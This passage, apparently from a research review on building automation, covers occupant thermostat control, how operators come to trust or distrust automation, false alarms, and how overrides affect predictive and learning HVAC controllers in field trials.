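The researchers compared energy use in 82 office zones that had Genie and 70 that had only wall thermostats. Zones with Genie used 3.5% less energy on weekdays, 31.6% more on weekends and 3.4% more overall, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The weekend increase still deserves attention because, if Genie had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in nine. Part of any real increase would come from keeping people comfortable while they worked, and part might come from heating or cooling that kept running after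 they had gone home.

In the Genie building, settings varied less through Genie than through the wall thermostats (a standard deviation of 2.0°F against 3.5°F), which may ease any fear facility managers have that people with more control will choose extreme settings. However, the manager had widened the range of 63 of the 152 wall thermostats after complaints, without tracking the changes, so some allowed larger swings than Genie did. Genie also accepted only one change every ten minutes, to protect the equipment, and gave people no control over shared spaces such as lobbies. The study therefore shows only that people used moderate control of their own offices responsibly.

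Giving occupants more control also can't settle disagreements between them. Two people who shared an office wanted different temperatures and changed the setting several times a day. Genie listed the rooms in each zone and encouraged people to consider their neighbors, but they had to work out conflicts in person.

The comments helped the building manager find stuck dampers, failed sensors and thermostats blocked by computers. About half of the users sent at least one comment, usually when they were very uncomfortable. One user reported that the room was at 64°F although the setting was at its maximum of 73°F. If these users had only been able to change the setpoint, the records would have shown what temperature they wanted but not that the equipment had failed to deliver it.

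The study also shows a problem with counting overrides from thermostat records. Some wall thermostats appeared to change their own settings in the middle of the night, and one recorded an impossible jump of 12°F. The researchers found these errors by inspecting the data, but an automatic count would have counted these changes as occupant overrides.

### Whether more control reduces bypassing

Several of these findings support the idea that people bypass controls less when they have more control themselves. The weather station's staff needed a light switch. Some people in Day and O'Brien's examples held a popsicle against the sensor to turn on the heat, and they would have had less reason to do so with a working thermostat. But the effect of control on comfort is separate from its effect on overriding, and the evidence for the two is very different.

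The evidence on comfort is mostly consistent. It includes the Genie survey, the Canadian interviews, and *Our Inherent Desire for Control*, which compared two prototype offices, one fully automated and one where people could operate the window and shading themselves. People were more satisfied with manual control. In the automated office, they became more aware of the conditions around them, which might make them quicker to object to a small fault.

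The best evidence on energy use comes from homes. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) followed 1,385 California households, some of them randomly chosen to receive a smart thermostat that let them schedule temperatures and change them remotely. Engineering estimates predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. Measured electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically significant.

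The households with smart thermostats overrode the schedule nearly 1.7 times a day, typically using more energy than the schedule would have. Overriding is therefore a plausible reason for the missing savings. Households that chose efficient settings saved about as much as the engineers had predicted, but Brandon and his coauthors warn that this comparison doesn't prove cause, because they sorted the households by what people did after the thermostats were installed.

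A Dutch field study comes closest to measuring the effect on overriding. For five months, researchers observed 40 offices with automatic exterior blinds that occupants could adjust by hand or switch out of automatic mode. *Building automation and perceived control* (2014) reports that occupants made 73.6% of the 3,433 recorded adjustments. Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues report in *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* that most occupants switched the automatic mode off.

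The 73.6% figure overstates how often people reversed the automation's decisions, because once someone had switched off the automatic mode, every later adjustment was manual. But the study shows that people with easy access to an off switch may use it often. The blinds failed as a way to reduce overrides, but an off switch is still better than a taped sensor for learning what people object to, because the system can record when someone uses it.

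Giving occupants more control could therefore increase overrides while reducing bypasses. Someone who used to trick a thermostat might start changing the setpoint openly, which would add overrides to the record even though the person was objecting no more than before. A manager who looked only at that record might wrongly conclude that the new control had made things worse.

None of these studies counted bypasses before and after giving people more control, so the claim that more control reduces bypassing is plausible but untested. The Genie building would have been a good place to test it, because occupants there used space heaters even in summer and one had taped a folder to the ceiling to deflect cold air. The researchers could have walked through the offices before Genie launched and again a year later, counting heaters, covered vents and blocked thermostats in zones with and without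 Genie.

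## How distrust of automation forms and when it is justified

An operator who keeps a fan running for a late meeting may trust the automation completely. Other times, people override the automation because they expect it to make a mistake, and they may be right. Psychologists have studied how this distrust forms, mostly in laboratory experiments and often with students running simulated factories. These experiments show how people can react to faulty automation, but not how often building operators react that way.

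### Trust and self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise machines, proposed in 1994 that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job themselves. They take manual control when self-confidence is higher and leave the automation on when trust is higher. Individuals also lean one way or the other, so a simple version of the rule is that a person uses the automation when

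*T* + *b* > *C*

where *T* is trust in the automation, *C* is self-confidence and *b* is the person's general preference for automation, which is negative for someone who likes manual control.

Under this rule, two operators with the same opinion of a controller can treat it differently. A veteran who has run the plant by hand for years may switch it off, while a newcomer may leave it on. The California operator who got 15 minutes of training and mostly left the settings alone would fit the rule, regardless of their opinion of the system.

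*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray studied trust using a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump responded wrongly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

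The evidence linking trust to manual control comes from a thesis that Moray supervised. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, used participants' changing ratings of trust and self-confidence and their individual preferences to predict how much they would use three automatic controllers. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation. Individual preferences explain part of that, so the figures do not show how well trust and self-confidence predict use on their own. The result held in another experiment with different faults. Participants also monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, so distrust can take up an operator's attention even if it never leads to an override.

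Some drivers also switch automation off because they expect it to fail. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driving automation, recruited through online Tesla communities. These users were probably keener on the automation than most drivers, but they still named actual or expected failure among their most common reasons for switching it off. Many took over before anything had gone wrong, in situations they thought they could handle better than the car.

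### What failed to replicate

Muir and Moray (1996) used a pasteurizing plant to study what trust consists of. The pump delivered the flow a participant requested, or missed it by a constant or random amount. The display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways, which made nine versions of the plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

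They also reported that trust rests first on faith that the machine will cope with future situations, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. A later experiment did not reproduce this sequence. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant, ran the experiment with 12 students in Japan, and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) published the result in a journal article, *Revisiting human-machine trust*. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists it as a failure to replicate.

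As before, participants who trusted the pump more left it on automatic for longer (a correlation of 0.31) and intervened less often (−0.48). But the analysis covered only nine people, because the other three had let the plant crash. Three of the nine ran the pump only by hand, and three ran it only on automatic. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect lasting differences between people, so it is weaker evidence that a person switches to manual when their trust falls.

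In the replication, participants rated their trust at 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it was wrong at random, while errors in the pump itself had no clear effect on overall trust. A building operator might likewise lose trust in a working valve because a bad sensor makes it look broken on the screen.

### How false alarms teach people to ignore a system

An alarm system can detect most faults and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose software checks equipment 10,000 times and a fault is present in 1% of those checks. The software detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It would then raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

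| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because healthy equipment is much more common than faulty equipment. If the alarms are independent, an operator new to this system has a 43% chance of seeing five false alarms in a row at the start. After that, many operators would no longer hurry to check the sixth.

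*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) explains why systems prone to false alarms are common. Designers want to avoid missing a dangerous event, so they set the threshold so low that even the slightest deviation triggers an alarm. People then respond to alarms more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

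Cutting the false-alarm rate of the software in the example from 5% to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are real from 15% to 48%. Detecting every fault would raise it only to 17%. But making an alarm less sensitive to reduce false alarms usually makes it miss more faults, so the designer needs a better sensor or a better diagnosis to reduce both.

Whether it is reasonable to ignore these alarms depends on how much harm a missed fault could do. An operator has to check 6.5 alarms, on average, to find one real fault, which takes three and a quarter hours at half an hour per alarm. That time is well spent if the fault could freeze and burst a heating coil, but perhaps not if a humidity sensor has drifted slightly and nothing depends on it. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right 85% of the time but will miss all 90 of the faults the software found.

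The operator in this example can also distrust the alarms but trust the software when it raises none, since a fault is then present in only about one in a thousand checks. Wiczorek and Meyer measure responses to alarms and to their absence separately, because someone may stop acting on alarms while still assuming that a quiet system is healthy.

### When people underuse an accurate aid

Wiczorek and Meyer also tested whether feedback helps people use an aid well. Eighty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors, deciding from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. They first worked alone and then with an automated aid that advised them to pass or reject each product. Half had an aid that was better at the task than they were, and half had one that was worse. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

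The researchers scored how well people could tell faulty products from good ones. For a judge who leans toward neither answer, their scores correspond to roughly these percentages:

| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 81% |
| Better aid alone | 90% |
| Students with the better aid, no feedback | 84% |
| Students with the better aid and feedback | 89% |
| Worse aid alone | 70% |
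| Students with the worse aid, with or without feedback | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid showed no statistically reliable improvement, although they could have reached 90% by always following its advice. Failing to use good advice in this way is disuse. Students with the worse aid did slightly worse than they had alone because they followed some of its bad advice, which is misuse. Feedback corrected most of the disuse but did not correct the misuse.

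These results do not support Lee and Moray's rule. Students who trusted the aid more after training did rely on it more, at least when it advised them to pass a product, but their self-confidence did not predict how they used it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel they should contribute something themselves, however good or bad it is. The rule may also suit some tasks better than others. Lee's participants chose between automatic and manual control, much as an operator does when overriding a system. These students could give the advice as much weight as they liked on every product, much as an operator does when reading an alarm.

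Feedback is valuable, but building operators seldom get any. An operator who locks a setpoint sees what the override did but not what the automation would have done.

### Why one failure outweighs one success

Yang and colleagues measured trust in an automated aid in an experiment with 75 people. Participants first studied 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw which one the aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

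Yang and colleagues found that a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took nearly three successes to make up for one failure. Earlier studies had found the same imbalance when the automation failed only once or twice, and this study showed that it persists when failures are common.

It may be rational for a failure to lower trust more than a success raises it. If someone keeps a running average of how often an aid is right, and it stands at 80%, a failure should lower it four times as much as a success raises it, because the failure is further from what the person expected. Despite the large drops after failures, participants' trust at the end matched the aid's quality fairly well, at 57 points for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

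Other parts of their reaction are harder to defend. When the aid was wrong, people who had first picked the right picture lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up with the wrong answer, but only 3.7 if they kept the right one, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. An operator might similarly lose little trust in a faulty sensor on a mild day and much more on a day when it leaves a boardroom cold, although the sensor is equally inaccurate on both.

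Participants in this experiment could see every success. In a building, nobody messages or calls the operator when the controls work, so the operator may hear about the automation only when it fails. Trust could then keep falling even if the system is very reliable. None of these experiments tested this, but it would follow if people can update their trust only on what they notice.

### Seeing an algorithm err

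People can also turn against automation that they have watched outperform them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast business students' performance from their real applications, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data. In the first of five studies, with 361 participants, some people saw how well the model did on 15 applicants, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

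The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had seen it perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

People don't necessarily dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These findings and those of the earlier studies can both be true, because the aversion in the earlier studies grew after people had seen the algorithm's errors. Building operators may therefore trust new automation at first, but quickly lose that trust once they see it make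 mistakes.

People can become much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have a little control over its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) gave 288 people a model that predicted how students would rank on a math test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and told them it was off by 17.5 points on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

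People who could adjust each of the model's forecasts changed them by 4.7 points on average, less than half of what they were allowed. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of people without this option, mainly because more of them used the model. In later studies, how much people were allowed to adjust the forecasts didn't affect whether they chose the model, and people who could make adjustments lost less confidence in the model after it made a mistake.

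An operator who is allowed to shift an optimizer's supply air temperature by 2°F might therefore leave the optimizer running instead of locking the setpoint. The experiments described here didn't test this. Their participants were mostly young people in a university laboratory, and the model outperformed them. If a controller depends on a broken sensor, a small adjustment won't fix the problem and could lead the operator to tolerate a system that should be switched off, so the operator also needs a full override.

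Automation can also lose trust by undoing what a person has just done. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, had 324 people use a simulated smart home online. People were less willing to accept the automation when it conflicted with their actions, for example by turning off a light they had turned on. These conflicts reduced trust more when the home acted by itself than when it left more of the decision to the person. An optimizer that accepts an operator's adjustment and then reverses it without notice an hour later might provoke the same reaction.

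### Whether building staff are right to distrust

The model in the forecasting studies was always the better choice, but building automation often has faults. The largest count of these faults, *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023), uses reports from fault detection software covering more than 60,000 pieces of equipment. This software checks data from the automation system for problems such as a stuck valve or a sensor whose reading never changes.

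On any given day, the software reported at least one fault on 40% of the 3,660 air handlers and 30% of the 53,865 terminal units studied. The researchers had not finished analyzing a third group, rooftop units. The most common problem in air handlers was a supply air temperature that did not match its setpoint, which the software reported at least once on 55% of them. An average building had 245 reported faults a month. Checking each for half an hour would take about 120 hours, or most of one person's working month.

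Some reported faults are not real, and the researchers did not measure how many were false. False alarms can add up because the software runs many different checks on each machine. If it ran 20 independent checks a day, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it would report a fault on about 40% of healthy air handlers each day. The actual rate is probably much lower. Crowe and colleagues also visited some of the buildings, and their preliminary results suggest that the reports were generally accurate.

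The software can go wrong in other ways. The seven organizations that supplied the data probably used different thresholds, so the same machine might count as faulty in one building and healthy in another. A fault that lasted one hour counted as a whole day. Many reports describe a symptom without its cause. Warm supply air, for example, may be due to a problem in the chilled water plant rather than in the air handler. An uncalibrated sensor can also cause the software to report faults incorrectly.

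The software may even count an override as a fault. If an operator locks a valve half open, the supply air can miss its setpoint, and the software may report that as an air handler problem. Using that report to justify the override would be circular reasoning.

The buildings were not a representative sample either. Owners who pay for fault detection may maintain their equipment better than other owners, so faults could be more common elsewhere. The data also don't show why some faults lasted so long. Staff may have judged them harmless, lacked the money to repair them or never read the reports.

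Even if every report were correct, 40% of air handlers would not necessarily run better by hand. A stuck valve stays stuck under manual control, and a faulty humidity sensor is no reason to override a fan's schedule. The figures do show that faults are common enough to make suspicion of a particular reading reasonable and worth checking. But neither the figures nor a long list of alarms justifies distrusting everything the system does.

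### Telling a justified override from disuse

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust can also be more or less specific. An operator whose trust is specific can doubt one outdoor sensor without doubting the whole system. The Tesla drivers who took over in bad weather but used the automation at other times also showed specific trust. Nordhoff accordingly distinguishes switching automation off on one occasion from lasting disuse.

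An override is justified while it is likely, given what the person could reasonably know, to produce a better result than the automation would, and otherwise it is disuse. The comparison has to include the comfort of everyone affected, the energy used and the safety of people and equipment.

The earlier example of an operator who sees 62°F supply air on the screen instead of the usual 55°F shows how to apply the test.

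| What to ask | Answer that supports the override | Answer that suggests disuse |
|---|---|---|
| What has the automation got wrong? | A thermometer in the duct reads 70°F, so the sensor is faulty | The thermometer also reads 62°F, and the controller chose that temperature to save energy |
| Does the override deal with that error? | The operator sets the cooling valve by hand, guided by the thermometer | The operator switches the whole air handler to manual |
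| Is the overall result better? | All the rooms return to a comfortable temperature | One warm room cools down and six others become cold |
| Does the reason still hold? | The new sensor has not arrived | Someone replaced the sensor a month ago |

Operators often have to act before they can find out what is wrong. Suppose that overriding a healthy controller wastes $40 of energy a day, while leaving a faulty one in charge costs $400 a day in lost work. If *q* is the chance that the controller is faulty, overriding is the better choice when

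*q* · 400 > (1 − *q*) · 40

which is true whenever *q* is above about 9%. The operator can therefore be right to override on a suspicion that will probably turn out to be mistaken. The next step is to fetch the thermometer. If it shows that the controller was right and the operator keeps the override anyway, a justified override has become disuse.

The same calculation can be used to identify misuse, which is relying on automation too much. If an operator thinks there is an even chance that the sensor has failed but leaves the controller in charge because they assume the computer knows best, they are making the more expensive mistake.

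Managers who review an override should judge it by what the operator knew at the time. If they judge it only by the outcome, they will repeat the error of the participants who blamed the aid more when they ended up with the wrong answer. A reviewer also needs to know what the automation would have done. The priority array still holds the optimizer's 57°F at a lower priority than the operator's 52°F, but someone has to release the override as a trial to find out how warm the meeting room would be at 57°F.

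A justified override can still go unreported. An operator who works around a faulty sensor without telling anyone makes a good decision for that day, but the sensor remains faulty and may mislead the next person on duty.

The test also cannot settle disputes about priorities. An operator and an energy manager may agree that the sensor works, that the controller is following its program and that three people on the north side are cold, but disagree about whether those people's comfort is worth the extra energy. Better sensors or more trust would not resolve that disagreement, so the building's owner has to decide which matters more.

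## What happened when predictive and learning controllers were put in real buildings

An operator who overrides an ordinary schedule can look up what the schedule would have done. That is harder with model predictive control, which makes a new plan every few minutes or hours, and harder still with reinforcement learning, which changes its behavior as results come in. Researchers have tested both in real buildings for about twenty years, but they have measured energy savings much more carefully than they have recorded what people did to the controllers.

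### What the field trials measured

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed every peer-reviewed field trial they knew of. They found 104 papers describing 206 tests, 52 in homes and 154 in commercial buildings. Those papers were only 4% of the 2,892 on such controllers.

In their judgment, 71% of the field papers used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. Some compared the new controller with a simulation of the old one. The error in such a simulation can be as large as the saving, and researchers adjust the simulation by hand, so they may unintentionally make the old controller look worse. Other tests lasted less than a week, which can overstate savings if the new controller lets the building cool down. It starts with warm walls and leaves cold ones, which the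 old controller then has to use energy to reheat.

The most common problem was controlling only a small part of a building. Commercial tests that did this reported average energy savings of 27%, against 13% for tests of whole buildings. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) explains the difference with a simulated two-zone building during five cold days. Advanced control let one zone cool down and cut its heating cost from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of $1.83. But heat then flowed in from the other zone, which cost $1.21 more to heat, so the building as a whole saved $0.62, about a third of the apparent figure.

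After removing the doubtful tests, Khabbazi and colleagues had 53 left. Cost savings averaged 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes, with longer tests given more weight. The same group's earlier review had put the savings in commercial buildings at 15% to 25%.

### What the trials leave unknown about overriding

Only 13 of the 104 papers reported what it cost to install, run or maintain the controller, or discussed related difficulties. The review sorts this information into equipment, data services, labor and cost-benefit analysis, and has no category for overrides. The 13% saving could therefore come from buildings where people left the controller alone or often switched it off.

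Many of the trials also gave people little opportunity to override anything. A quarter of the commercial tests took place in laboratories, which usually have no occupants. Of the commercial tests with a known length, only 27% lasted a month or more, but forgotten overrides can build up over months or years. Researchers watched the buildings closely, so they could deal with a complaint before an operator lost patience.

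The way researchers calculate savings can hide overrides too. Suppose a controller saves 20% on the days it runs, and operators switch it off on three days in ten. If the building would otherwise use about the same amount of energy every day, the owner saves 14% overall. A researcher who leaves out the override days will still report 20%.

There can be a good reason to leave those days out. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers in a house, so it includes only days on which one of them ran for at least 20 hours. Technical failures caused the interruptions to the learning controller, but in a building where people switched the controller off, the same rule would remove the evidence that they had objected. A trial could avoid this by reporting results with and without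 the excluded days, along with the number of days excluded and the reasons.

### Complaints, frustrated operators and earlier promises

Accounts from people who install these controllers suggest that objections from occupants and operators matter a great deal. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) summarizes a 2023 workshop of researchers, companies and government staff. James Dice, founder of the building-technology firm Nexus Labs, argued that savings have to be painless for occupants and operators. A few complaints or one frustrated operator can end a project, however much energy it promises to save.

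Participants from utilities and government agencies said that decision-makers see the savings as fragile, because an operator can easily switch off a controller, while insulation keeps saving energy without the operator's support. The workshop produced no count of projects that ended with the controller switched off, and its participants had an interest in explaining why their technology had not spread. Still, they were describing their own difficulties, and their account fits what operators said about how much complaints matter.

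New vendors also face distrust because of earlier vendors' failures. Vince Cushing, who runs the control company QCoefficient, said that previous companies had "poisoned the well" by promising to optimize buildings and then failing to deliver. Customers now ask new vendors how they will avoid the same problems. Henze and colleagues suggest that companies might avoid words such as "optimization" and "artificial intelligence". Avoiding those words may help a vendor get a first meeting, but operators who have seen such products fail still have good reason to ask for evidence that a new one works.

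In one version of QCoefficient's service, the software plans the next day's room temperature setpoints, and an operator checks them before they go to the automation system. According to Cushing, this builds trust and simplifies cybersecurity. An operator who knows about a late meeting can object before the room becomes uncomfortable. The workshop paper doesn't report how often operators rejected a plan.

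Researchers sometimes avoid objections by leaving out the people most likely to object. Austin Lin and Johanna Mathieu tested rapid changes to temperature setpoints in 18 university buildings. They told the workshop that some managers and occupants were protective of their spaces, and the team excluded sensitive spaces from the experiments. This was considerate, but a low number of complaints in such a study would be weak evidence of how people in the excluded spaces would have reacted.

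### What vendors claim and what evaluators find

Cushing told the workshop that QCoefficient can reliably cut annual electricity bills by 30%. Evaluations of other commercial products have found smaller savings. *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control* (Blum, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 study of a commercial predictive controller in an office, a courthouse, a hospital and a high school. The controller saved between 0% and 9% of heating and cooling energy over 7 to 15 months. The figures are not directly comparable, because a bill also includes charges for peak demand, which a controller can reduce without saving much energy.

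*Performance Evaluation of an Occupancy-Based HVAC Control System in an Office Building* (Lin, Casillas and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-year evaluation of a commercial product in Washington, DC. The product used machine learning and counts of the people on each floor to decide when to start and stop the air handlers. It cut their running time by 2 hours and 35 minutes each weekday, but the pandemic had reduced occupancy to about 5% of normal. The evaluators therefore used a simulation to estimate the savings in a full building, which were 6.1% of its total energy use.

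That product left one important decision to the operator, who chose the time after which it could shut down an air handler early. Even then, the floor had to have been empty for 15 minutes. An operator who expected people back from a late lunch could set a later time and leave the rest of the automation running. Lin and colleagues note that very few papers describe how such controls perform when a building's own staff use them.

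### The Berkeley office

The fullest account of a predictive controller in use comes from an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where researchers tested one on two floors at intervals between 2020 and 2025. Before the first trial, the fans in the four rooftop units ran at nearly the same speed all year, with no schedule for unoccupied hours. On mild days they delivered about 80% of their design airflow. The predictive controller supplied cooler air in the morning and cut airflow to about 50% of design. If fan power roughly follows the cube rule described earlier for pumps, a fan at 50% uses about a quarter of the power it uses at 80%.

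Blum and colleagues estimate that the controller saved about 40% of heating and cooling energy over 31 days in the fall of 2020. The laboratory's facilities engineers then wrote simpler rules that imitated it. These rules set the supply air temperature according to outdoor weather, adjusted system pressure and followed an occupancy schedule. According to Henze and colleagues, the simpler rules kept much of the saving with far less complexity.

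That is plausible, because much of the original waste came from fans that never slowed down, and slowing a fan doesn't require a forecast. Rules are also easier to challenge. An engineer can read a rule, see why the supply air is at 62°F and change the number if it is wrong. The predictive controller's choice of temperature depends on a building model, a weather forecast and the relative weight given to comfort and energy.

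But Henze and colleagues don't say how much of the saving the rules kept, and later results complicate their account. In *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*, Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026) report that an updated predictive controller used 45% less energy than the building's normal control in trials during 2023 and 2024, after the engineers had introduced their rules. Suppose the building originally used 100 units of energy, then 60 with the first controller, and 70 with the rules, which kept three quarters of the saving. A further 45% cut would reduce that to about 39 units, far below the 60 used with the first controller.

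A larger saving is possible because the updated controller could also turn the units on and off outside working hours, and the later trials covered all four seasons. The rules may also have kept less of the saving than the workshop summary suggests. Either way, the building shows that a short trial of a complex controller can help staff improve a simple one, but it doesn't show that the simple one makes the complex one unnecessary.

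The Berkeley team made it easy for operators to take back control. An operator could switch off predictive control for the whole system or for a single rooftop unit. If no signal arrived from the predictive controller for 20 minutes, the building's normal control took over. The relevant people received emails and text messages about when and how control had changed hands, including when an operator used the switch. Zanetti and colleagues, who review all five years, don't report how often operators used the switch.

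They do describe operators intervening in another way once, during a nearby wildfire, when staff closed the outdoor air dampers completely to keep out the smoke. The controller kept planning as if it could still cool the building with outside air, and it malfunctioned. The operators were clearly right, and anyone could know what they had done, but the controller had no way to account for it.

The researchers responded by adding a wildfire mode. The controller normally had to bring in a minimum amount of outdoor air. Wildfire mode sets both the minimum and the maximum to zero, so the controller can plan to use no outdoor air and can't rely on having any. The operators' override led to a permanent improvement in the controller. If staff had closed the dampers without anyone telling the researchers why, the team might have looked for a software fault instead.

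A controller's correct behavior can also look like a fault. In March 2025, one rooftop unit had lost all its cooling and another had lost half, so the researchers entered the new limits into the controller. It then ran the fans all night to cool the building with outside air before a warm day. This reduced discomfort around midday, though it first made some areas too cold. An operator who arrived early to find the fans blowing cold air into an empty building would have had good reason to stop them, unless the screen showed why they were running.

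According to the paper's table, the whole effort took about 354 person-days for 104 days of predictive control. (The paper's conclusion gives 327, which matches the table's total without the last of the three projects.) Most of this was development work that a company would not repeat in full for every building. A considerable part went into collecting data, matching sensor names and guarding against software failures.

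Zanetti and colleagues propose that AI agents could eventually do some of this work, with one agent watching the controller and calling for a person when necessary. They warn that this agent could make the same kinds of mistakes it is supposed to catch, and argue that facility managers would need to be able to understand and check its decisions.

### How an override corrupts what a controller learns

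A learning controller can misinterpret an override long after the person who made it has forgotten about it. Suppose that on a winter day the controller commands 68°F to save energy, but someone has fixed the setpoint at 72°F, so the room stays at 72°F. If the log records the command but not the override, the controller learns that its command has no effect.

The error is more dangerous when people override only some of the time. Suppose the controller sometimes commands 72°F and sometimes 68°F, and the room always reaches the setpoint actually in force. If people hold 72°F during a share *p* of the hours in which the controller commands 68°F, the average effect of the four-degree cut will appear to be

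4 · (1 − *p*)

degrees. A controller that believes this will issue a lower command to get the room it wants.

| Share of 68°F hours in which someone holds 72°F | Apparent effect of a 4°F cut | Command issued to get a 68°F room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4°F | 68°F |
| Half | 2°F | 64°F |
| Three quarters | 1°F | 56°F |
| All | None | No command seems to work |

If people override half the time, the controller will start to command 64°F. That command has no effect while someone holds the setpoint at 72°F. When that person releases the override, the room drops to 64°F, and the next person has a better reason to override. The log also makes the 68°F command look comfortable, because the room was at 72°F whenever anyone objected.

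A predictive controller with a fixed model does not have this problem. It may send commands that have no effect for a few hours, but it works normally again once someone releases the override. Many predictive controllers, however, update their models. The Berkeley controller re-estimated parts of its model every day, and any controller that does so can learn the same false lesson if its data contain commands instead of the values in force.

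### Mismatched data in an Indiana house

Mulayim and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they ran a learning controller and a predictive controller for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both saved energy by changing a heat pump's thermostat setpoint. Compared with normal operation and adjusted for weather, the savings were 20.9% for the learning controller and 18.1% for the predictive one. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 23 days of data for each controller.

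Much of the learning controller's saving came from keeping the house cooler. When the researchers also adjusted for indoor temperature, its saving fell to 8.0%, against 11.3% for the predictive controller. Occupants reported discomfort three times during the learning controller's month. Two of those times, the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had asked for at that time. The controller's score counted only energy use and the distance from the requested temperature, so the score would have recorded no discomfort on either occasion.

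Communication faults sometimes kept commands from reaching the thermostat. If the system logged such a command as carried out, the controller would learn from a setpoint change that had never happened. Mulayim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat to confirm each change, and excluding the data from learning when the setpoint does not match the command. Their recommendation was meant for technical faults, but reading the setpoint back would also reveal when a person had changed it.

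They accepted a less obvious mismatch. The controller planned how much power the heat pump should use, but it could only send the thermostat a temperature. The thermostat used its own sensor in a different place and often stopped the heating earlier than planned. By the end of the month, the controller's model implied that sunshine cooled the house. The researchers think the mismatch and a lack of variety in the data may have contributed to such errors. The controller still saved energy, so saving energy doesn't prove that a controller has learned an accurate model of the building.

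### What is lost when the data are deleted

Removing mismatched data makes sense when a network fault caused the mismatch, because the fault gives no information about the building or the people in it. An override, however, shows that someone objected to the controller's setting. Suppose the controller commands 68°F for 100 hours and people override it in 30 of them. If the software deletes those 30 hours, the controller is left with 70 hours at 68°F and no record of any objection. Nothing in that data would lead it to change its behavior, so people will have to keep overriding it.

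The deleted hours are also unlikely to be typical. If people object mainly on very cold mornings or when a room is full, the controller will have the least data about the conditions in which it performs worst.

Deletion can even remove useful information about the building. The Indiana researchers found it easier to model the house from data in which the occupants had lowered the thermostat every night than from data with a nearly constant setpoint, because each change showed how quickly the house cooled or warmed. A person who raises the setpoint from 68°F to 72°F provides similar information, if the log is accurate.

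| What the log keeps from the hour | What the controller can learn about the building | What it can learn about people |
|---|---|---|
| The command, 68°F | A false lesson: its command has no effect | Nothing |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The setpoint in force, 72°F | How the room responds to 72°F | Nothing |
| Both values, and that a person chose 72°F | How the room responds to 72°F | Someone objected to 68°F in those conditions |

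In a building that uses BACnet, the software can read both values from the priority array, if the setpoint has one. It can then update its model of the building with the value in force and record the override separately as an objection.

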